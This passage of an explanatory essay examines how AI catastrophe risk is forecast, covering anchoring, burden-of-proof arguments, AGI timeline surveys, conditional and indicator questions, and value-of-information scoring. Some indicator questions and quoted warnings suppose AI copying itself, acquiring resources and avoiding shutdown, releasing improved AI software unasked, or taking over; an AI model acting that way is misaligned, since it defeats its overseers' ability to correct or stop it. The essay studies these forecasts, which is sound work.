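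titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers one has in mind. Percentages bring to mind figures between 1 and 100, while odds and lightning strikes bring to mind very rare events. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results, one of its employees guessed that the effect would be weaker for experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. But even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds made the AI experts' answers 100 times lower, their median would be 0.03% rather than 3%.

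People can also overestimate a risk by trying to be humble. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely a huge Yellowstone eruption is in the next 50 years. He thinks going below 5% would be overconfident, but 5% is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years. Ignorance alone can't justify such a minimum, because the same reasoning would apply to supervolcanoes. With AI, though, people can also point to how fast the systems have been improving.

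Even with more data, estimates might still depend on assumptions. titotal takes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern, and extends the curve to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of such an attack over 50 years. titotal advises against taking the estimate seriously, because it extrapolates to attacks millions of times deadlier than most of those observed. A slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times lower.

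The tournament results also suggest that participants' general outlook strongly influenced their estimates. Those who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, and very few participants changed their minds. People may have sensible reasons for their outlook, such as a belief that societies are fragile, but 30 experts who share an outlook provide much less evidence than 30 who reached their estimates independently.

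The result then depends partly on who is asked. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' question. Their average was 50.5%, about three times the researchers'. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI.

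Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that scoring rules can also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster loses heavily for underestimating a rare event, but loses almost nothing for saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Someone unsure where the probability falls in that range has a reason to report the higher end. This can't explain the tournament's long-range estimates, because the organisers used reciprocal scoring for those.

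### Uncertainty in both directions

If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too weak to support one of 0.01%. Critics of the estimates have the same problem even if they use words instead of numbers, because calling a risk "negligible" is still a forecast, though a vaguer one.

Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by advising governments not to restrict AI development, saying that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that they can't be confident of this if nobody can forecast the risk. The reader agreed that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, but thought the same should hold if the risk is high.

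Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. People are using high estimates to argue for limits on what others may do, so they have to justify those estimates and address any reasons to think them inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor find the possible reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and in any case irrelevant. They would demand the same justification from anyone who used low estimates to argue for restrictions.

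In 2026 they developed this view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want stronger justification for a policy if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would prefer governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic biology products more carefully, which would help against biological attacks whether or not AI was involved.

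The burden-of-proof rule, which determines who has to produce evidence, is a reasonable principle for governments, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. A person can accept the rule and still consider 5% her best estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, who don't have to justify their choices to the public.

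The rule is also harder to apply when waiting for evidence is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. Supporters of restrictions would say this is true of AI. Opponents would reply that one could say the same of almost any imagined disaster, and that governments can't restrict everything.

A government that invests in resilience still needs some idea of how likely different dangers are to decide which to prepare for and how much to spend. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 8 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 80,000, which would justify very different budgets.

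Some decisions depend less on the exact estimates, because people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree that it deserves more money. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the AI experts'.

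### A sceptical position that doesn't depend on distance

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both changed the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to detect it early. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

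They give no probability of catastrophe, and their position does not depend on 2100 being far away. They think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, and they expect this to happen more slowly than AI improves. If they are right, many of AI's effects will arrive gradually and leave time to respond, even if very capable systems appear soon.

That is much more reassuring about jobs than about deliberate attacks. As Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, an attacker can use AI to cause harm before organisations adopt it. They rely on resilience to deal with attacks, and they doubt that governments have done enough to build it.

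### When forecasters expect AGI

Most of the risk in these estimates comes from AI more capable than today's, so the timing of the risk depends on when people expect such systems. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

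The experts' median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives roughly the following chances.

| By the end of | Chance of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

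So on these experts' figures, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. The table also implies that half of their total probability of AGI falls within the next 24 years, about as far ahead as the nuclear specialists were forecasting in 1997.

Some people at AI companies expect it much sooner. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to a report by Digg. Minimal AGI may be easier to reach than AGI as the panel defines it, which could explain part of the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a change in wording moved the median date in one survey by more than 69 years.

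### Warnings about the next few years

Some recent warnings cover periods well within the range that forecasting tournaments have tested. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

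The difficulty of seeing decades ahead is not a reason to dismiss these warnings. The other objections still apply in full, since no AI has ever taken over, and a good record on ordinary three-year questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting such an event. Neither man gave a number in these statements, and readers could take "high risk" to mean anything from 5% to 80%. Sinha also complains that public alarm about AI safety has returned about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, and that talk of rogue minds distracts people from what the systems do.

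Checking a short-term forecast will also reveal less than one might hope. Suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI takeover in the next three years is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. If the three years pass safely, she should still give a 44% chance that the 20% figure was right, because a 20% risk usually doesn't materialise.

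## Conditional questions: separating whether from when

An estimate of catastrophe by 2100 combines a guess about when AI will become capable enough to cause one with a guess about what will happen then. Forecasters can separate the two by estimating when a stated capability will arrive, such as AI that outperforms human researchers, and then giving the chance of a catastrophe within a few years of its arrival. The second estimate answers a conditional question, meaning a question about how likely one event is if another happens. People may be able to judge what such AI would do in its first five years even if they can't tell whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2080.

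Tetlock and colleagues recommend a similar split for nuclear war. They would ask whether anyone will ever use a nuclear weapon in combat and, if so, by what dates this will be 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened.

### The estimate as a sum

To get back to an estimate for 2100, one divides the years until then into periods, multiplies two probabilities for each period, and adds the results:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = Σ P(capability arrives in period k) × P(catastrophe within 5 years, if it arrives in period k) + remainder

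The remainder covers catastrophes that happen more than five years after the capability arrives, or without it.

A forecast to 2100 has to look far ahead mainly because AGI might arrive late, but the arrival date may not affect the estimate much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe within five years of AGI's arrival is 6%, whenever it arrives. The expert panel surveyed in 2026 gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, which would make the total chance of catastrophe about 4.8%, however the 80% is spread over the decades. A forecaster who knows only that the chance of arrival is between 50% and 100% still gets a total between 3% and 6%. But if she accepts the 80% and can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 0.1% or 20%, her total could be anything from 0.08% to 16%.

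Arrival dates matter more if the danger depends on them. If the conditional chance of catastrophe is 10% for arrival before 2040 and 2% for later arrival, the total risk is 8% when the entire 80% chance of arrival falls before 2040 and 1.6% when it all falls later. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) shows a risk of 28% if AGI arrives in the 2030s, 16% if it arrives between 2040 and 2059, and 15% if it arrives later in the century. It isn't clear how many forecasters these figures reflect.

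### Two people who agree on 18%

Splitting a forecast can also reveal disagreements that don't show in the overall probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea will be a nuclear power within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Both arrive at 18%, assuming that a collapsed regime can't build one.

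North Korea survived and tested a weapon in 2006. The table shows the Brier scores these two people would have received.

| Forecaster | Survival | Bomb, if the regime survives | Bomb by 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the regime to collapse | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Expected it to survive without a bomb | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The two forecasters look equally bad on the plain question. Their answers to the separate questions show that one misjudged the regime's stability and the other misjudged its weapons programme. If the regime had collapsed, though, the question about a bomb would have been void, and nobody would have learned whose view of the weapons programme was better.

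The forecasting site Metaculus introduced this kind of question in 2023 with *Introducing Conditional Pairs*. In one example, forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if the rival search engine Bing won 5% of the market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. The site scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. *Conditional Series*, a set of such questions from the research organisation Ought, was meant partly to check whether forecasts were consistent. For example, anyone who accepts both Alphabet figures must put the overall chance between 44% and 56%.

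### A pilot on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

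| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

When both groups assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, most of their disagreement about acceleration disappeared. The superforecasters also seem to have doubted that AI would get that far in time. They gave acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance under the condition. Someone with those forecasts can't consistently give the condition more than a 44% chance, because 18% of anything larger would exceed 8%. This is only a rough guide, because both figures are medians. Both groups expected to learn little from AI beating humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected it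 by 2027.

The groups disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the estimates remained far apart. For example, tripling both would raise 18% to 54% and 0.4% to 1.2%.

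The experts and the superforecasters may not have been imagining the same condition. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this. They doubted that even AGI would cause such upheaval, because of physical obstacles and human intervention. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the wording of the question.

A pilot this small can't show what experts in general believe. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians a lot.

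A broader survey found a similar pattern in forecasts of the US economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses humans at most tasks, they expected annual GDP growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with the 2.5% that the median respondent in each group expected overall. The experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

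If the same is true of catastrophe, agreeing on when AGI will arrive would leave most of the dispute unresolved, and the difficulty of forecasting dates decades ahead would explain little of the gap between high and low estimates.

### When the date is wrong

A conditional estimate can remain useful even when the forecast of when the condition will be met turns out to be wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

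Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Anyone relying on the survey could then replace 0.3% with 1.5% without waiting for a new survey. If the experts had given only 0.3%, nobody would have known how much of that estimate depended on the mistaken date.

The 1.5% may still have needed revision. When AI passes a test years earlier than experts expected, the test may have been easier than they thought, or may have required fewer of the abilities that make a person dangerous. People who answered "if AI passes this test by 2026" should have taken that possibility into account, but it is hard to work out in advance what one would conclude from a surprise.

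A later trial gave some reason for doubt. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 77 people about an experiment in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to AI to complete the three main tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

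Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and gave new estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said how they would respond to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the novices with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded, the median estimate would be 0.7%. Researchers can check whether people later revise their forecasts as they said they would, but that would not show that the revised forecasts are accurate.

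### How much of the horizon disappears

Metaculus has a question that closely matches the proposal, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Forecasters put the chance at 2% in October 2025 and 1% a year later. At that point, the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system was November 2030, which would put the end of the five years in 2035.

An estimate for 2100 also has to cover the 65 years after that, which the formula puts in the remainder. Even a hazard of 0.05% a year would add 3.2% over those years, more than the chance of extinction in the first five years. Much of the danger could come after the first five years. The median forecast on Metaculus for the time between a weaker form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months, with a range of eight months to almost ten years. Asking about the first 20 years after AGI would cover more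 of the danger, but it would bring back much of the long horizon that the question was meant to avoid.

A catastrophe could also happen without AI ever meeting the question's definition. One contributor to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a discussion of a forecasting group's dates for AGI, objects to splitting the risk for this reason. The contributor likes one easily checked milestone, the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of that in any earlier year. But economic effects probably lag behind the most advanced AI, so a catastrophe could come before that milestone.

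Conditional questions also require people to imagine the world in which the condition holds. If AGI arrives in 2080, the danger will depend on the governments, companies and safety methods of that time, which are as hard to foresee as the date. Even the first few years after an early arrival are hard to picture. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions, most of which assume that AGI has not caused extinction. In October 2026, when only 28 people had answered, the median forecast for the share of Americans in work five years after AGI was 40%, with a range from 18% to 56%. They were very unsure about an ordinary economic statistic, and the chance of a catastrophe may depend on many such features of society.

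### Conditional probabilities are not effects

The difference between two conditional forecasts may not equal the effect of the condition, even when both forecasts are perfect. In the invented example below, a safety law halves the risk of catastrophe whether AI turns out to be dangerous or fairly safe, but governments are much more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous.

| Kind of AI | Chance that AI is of this kind | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
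|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Fairly safe | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

The chance of a catastrophe is 6.8% if the law passes and 2.0% if it doesn't. The law mostly passes when AI is dangerous, so its passage is evidence that AI is dangerous. Comparing only the two figures would therefore wrongly suggest that the law itself more than triples the risk.

The same caution applies to dates. If forecasters think AGI in the 2030s is riskier than AGI in the 2050s, it doesn't follow that delaying AGI by 20 years would reduce the risk by the difference between their two estimates. An early arrival might be a sign that companies were racing, and a deliberate delay might not change how they behave.

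This doesn't make the sum wrong, because the formula for the total needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, but it matters when someone uses the parts to choose a policy. In the survey on epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic in that world at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A policymaker can reasonably read the difference as the benefit of the safeguards if the experts imagined someone imposing them on an otherwise unchanged world, but not if they also considered why governments and companies had acted.

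Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the condition at random, as the trial with novices did, but nobody can randomly assign AGI or a national law.

### Multiplying many steps

Some people go further and divide the path to catastrophe into many steps, then multiply the probabilities. Small errors in the same direction compound. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give 35% overall, but someone who cautiously puts each step at 80% gets 11%.

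People may also forget that each probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened. If two events each have a 50% chance and are unrelated, the chance of both is 25%. If the second is 90% likely once the first has happened, the chance of both is 45%. Success at one step in AI development often makes the next more likely, because the same cause, such as heavy investment, helps with both. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

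These errors tend to make the product too low, but the product can be the chance of survival rather than the chance of catastrophe. Someone could list ten things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each a 90% chance, and conclude that catastrophe is 65% likely. The choice of which outcome to break down can therefore matter more than any single probability. Forecasters can limit the problem by using only a few steps and checking the product against a direct estimate of the same outcome. Researchers also use branching conditional questions to find out which events would change people's minds, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues do in *Conditional Trees*.

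### Scoring conditional forecasts

There is little evidence on whether conditional forecasts are as accurate as plain ones. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* scores a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned before the 2020 US election. Forecasters predicted five national statistics for the end of 2022, once assuming that Donald Trump would win and once assuming that he would lose. Trump lost, so only the forecasts that assumed his defeat could be scored. Those for GDP and the stock market did better than spreading the probability evenly over the permitted answers, and the other three did worse. For example, forecasters expected 100,000 to 300,000 deaths from COVID-19, but there were about 750,000.

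The forecasts for the two outcomes were also close together. Forecasters expected the US to rank about 20th in the World Happiness Report if Trump won and 18th if he lost. It came 15th, so the error was more than twice the difference between the two forecasts. For COVID deaths, the error was about 13 times the difference. The essay suggests that differences this small compared with the error are more likely to be noise. They could still be right, because forecasters who failed to foresee new variants would have predicted too few deaths under either president, and those errors would cancel out in the difference. Nobody can check whether the differences were right, because only one candidate won.

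These results don't show whether conditioning the forecasts helped or hurt, because the same people did not make unconditional forecasts of the same statistics. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a larger test, with about 60 conditional questions over 14 months, but there seems to be no published comparison of its forecasts with unconditional ones.

Such a comparison would need many questions, because conditions often aren't met. If 100 conditions each have a 10% chance of being met, only about ten of the forecasts that assume them will be scored. Asking for one forecast that assumes the condition is met and another that assumes it isn't, as the Conditional Cup did, guarantees that one of them will be scored. But when the condition is unlikely, that is usually the second forecast.

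The questions closest to AI catastrophe are the hardest to score. On Metaculus, 329 forecasters estimated a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity. Their forecasts can be scored only if a catastrophe occurs. If the answer to the question about extinction after AGI were yes, nobody would be left to award points, so forecasters who care only about their score should answer 0%.

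Researchers have already scored some forecasts of when AI will reach a capability, which are much easier to check than forecasts of whether a catastrophe will follow. They can also score conditional forecasts about smaller effects, such as how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. But AGI will arrive at most once, so a forecast of the chance of catastrophe within five years of its arrival can be tested at most once. Five years without a catastrophe would do little to show whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate.

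## Near-term questions as substitutes for long-run ones

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 for decades, so researchers have looked for questions that resolve within a few years and still bear on the long-run risk. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's version of this idea, in which planners imagine several futures, then ask clusters of near-term questions whose answers give early signs of which future is coming. These indicator questions help only if people who disagree about the distant future would change their minds in response to the answers.

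### An eight-week search for indicators

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

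Every participant estimated the chance that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants then argued on a forum and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

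Neither group's estimates changed much. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

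The participants and organisers also suggested about 250 indicators, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be yes, and how likely catastrophe would be if it was. The organisers then paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much learning the answer should shrink each pair's disagreement. The table shows the result for the median pair on some of the questions. A negative figure means that the pair should disagree more after learning the answer.

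| What might happen by 2030 | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, sceptics | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| A robot controlled by AI assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
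| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 1.6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | −1.6% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

The question about copying and shutdown, which METR or a similar group would settle, was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs, but answering it would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. Nobody asked how people would respond to several surprises at once, so we don't know how much disagreement answering the questions together would remove.

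This is partly because the two groups disagree about timing. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included halving the human population and making most people miserable. The median sceptic gave these a 30% chance over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave them 40%. But the concerned group put 35% before 2100, while the sceptics put 7.6% before 2100 and 20% after 2200. If the sceptics expect the danger to come centuries from now, they would learn very little from seeing no sign of it by 2030.

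### One update, worked through

The median pair on the question about copying and shutdown is a concerned participant, whom the organisers call Yael, and a sceptic, whom they call Blake.

| | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Estimate if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Estimate if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

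Bayes' rule connects these numbers. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is in a world heading for catastrophe with how probable it is in a world that isn't. Yael's answers imply that testers would find the abilities in 42% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 28% of the others, a ratio of 1.48. Her starting odds of catastrophe are 0.229 ÷ 0.771 = 0.297. Multiplying them by 1.48 gives odds of 0.439, or a probability of 30.5%. If the testers find nothing, the ratio is 58% to 72%, or 0.81, and her estimate falls to 19.4%.

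Blake's likelihood ratio for the same discovery is only 1.10. A positive finding would therefore widen the gap between Yael and Blake from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3, while a negative one would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues weight these two results using a 22% chance of a positive finding, a compromise between Yael's and Blake's forecasts. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the expected reduction is 5.35%. In percentage points, the expected gap is 21.7, about one point less than now.

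The expected gap is still 22.7 points, however, under Yael's own forecast of 31.5%. A forecaster who expects new evidence to lower her estimate on average has reason to lower it now, and Blake's estimate barely changes whatever the testers find. The one-point narrowing comes from giving weight to Blake's view that the testers will probably find nothing.

At the end of 2030, anyone will be able to score the 31.5% and the 15%, but not the likelihood ratios. If Yael adopted Blake's ratio of 1.10, a positive finding would raise her estimate to 24.6% instead of 30.5%, and no event before 2100 would show which was right. Doctors can measure the likelihood ratio of a blood test because they have followed thousands of patients with and without the disease. For AI, the equivalent would be a record of many civilisations that built it, some of which were destroyed. People who use an indicator question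 therefore still have to choose a ratio that they can't check.

The participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would raise or lower their estimate of catastrophe. The organisers asked how their estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten people said their estimate would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

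People may also expect to learn almost nothing from an event they consider unlikely. One of the 2030 questions asked whether AI would solve at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems, such as the Collatz conjecture. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved one and 24% if it didn't.

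### Measuring what a question is worth

To rank its indicators, the Forecasting Research Institute uses a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve her forecast of the long-run outcome. Suppose her estimate is p now and will be q once she learns the answer. If q is right, switching to it improves her expected logarithmic score by

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

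The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 28%. Otherwise it would drop to 15.7%. D is 0.018 for a yes and 0.006 for a no, so the average, weighted by her probabilities, is 0.010. If an oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, the average would be 0.50. The question is therefore worth about 2% of the maximum, which was fairly good by the project's standards. The median value of each participant's single best question was about 5% of the maximum for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

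Because the measure includes the chance of each answer, alarming but improbable events score low. The sceptics said that an AI disaster followed soon after by a larger one would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they gave such a sequence only about a 0.25% chance by 2030, so they expected to learn very little from the question. Starting from a low estimate also limits how much they can expect to change it. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later raise it to 1%.

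For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would revise their estimates if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would revise theirs if respected safety researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would not respond at all to a change of mind among the safety researchers. It is sensible to respond when people whose reasoning one trusts change their minds, because the change suggests they have learned something important. But these questions are not much use as an early warning, because they don't specify what those people would have to learn.

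### Conditional trees

In a separate project, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews with experts would produce better indicators. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, to estimate the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Each person then named events that would substantially change this estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewer could put an event on a branch of a diagram and ask what would matter next if it happened, so the researchers call the result a conditional tree.

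The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. For comparison, they did the same for some of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The table gives the average value of information for the best interview questions and for some of the popular ones, as a percentage of the maximum.

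| Question | Source | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut off many people in a country from their money, votes, movement or other basics (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Success of a plan to align very advanced AI with human intentions | Forecasting site | 0.28% |
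| AI equals humans in certain exams | Forecasting site | 0.14% |

The comparison slightly favours the interviews, because people on forecasting sites usually write questions that interest them, not questions meant to give clues about extinction. The ratings also come from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, who answered very quickly. Each rating depends on the rater's own likelihood ratios, so a question can score highly because the rater is wrong about what its answer would mean. The researchers suggest checking in 2030 whether the forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. That would test how well they predicted their own changes, but not whether the changes were justified.

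Even the best of these questions would give the forecasters only about a sixteenth as much information as an oracle could. It also concerns mass deaths caused by AI, which a government would hope to prevent rather than use as an indicator.

### Does a good record carry over?

Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, and the results will show which group forecast better. Forecasting Research Institute researchers leave open how much we should then trust that group's estimate for 2100. The 2022 tournament has not yet helped answer this, because participants' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

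The mathematics question shows why a good record is hard to interpret. The median sceptic thought a yes twice as likely as the median concerned participant did. If the answer is yes, someone who initially trusted both groups equally and judged them on this question alone should favour the sceptics by two to one. But it would be odd to move towards the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% because of a mathematical result that both groups considered almost irrelevant to catastrophe. The same problem arises with the 2022 tournament, where the AI experts, who were more worried, did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks. Using such results requires an estimate of how much more often people who are right about these questions are also right about catastrophe, and nobody has data on that.

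Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that if someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record wouldn't make the prediction more credible. The questions in AI tournaments may be more closely related to an AI catastrophe than elections are to aliens, since some concern dangerous abilities. But the analogy is fair to the extent that predicting a test score requires different knowledge from predicting whether people will lose control of AI.

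### Catching a forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, even if skill did carry over, a track record couldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point.

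Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F scores better under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect such a bias.

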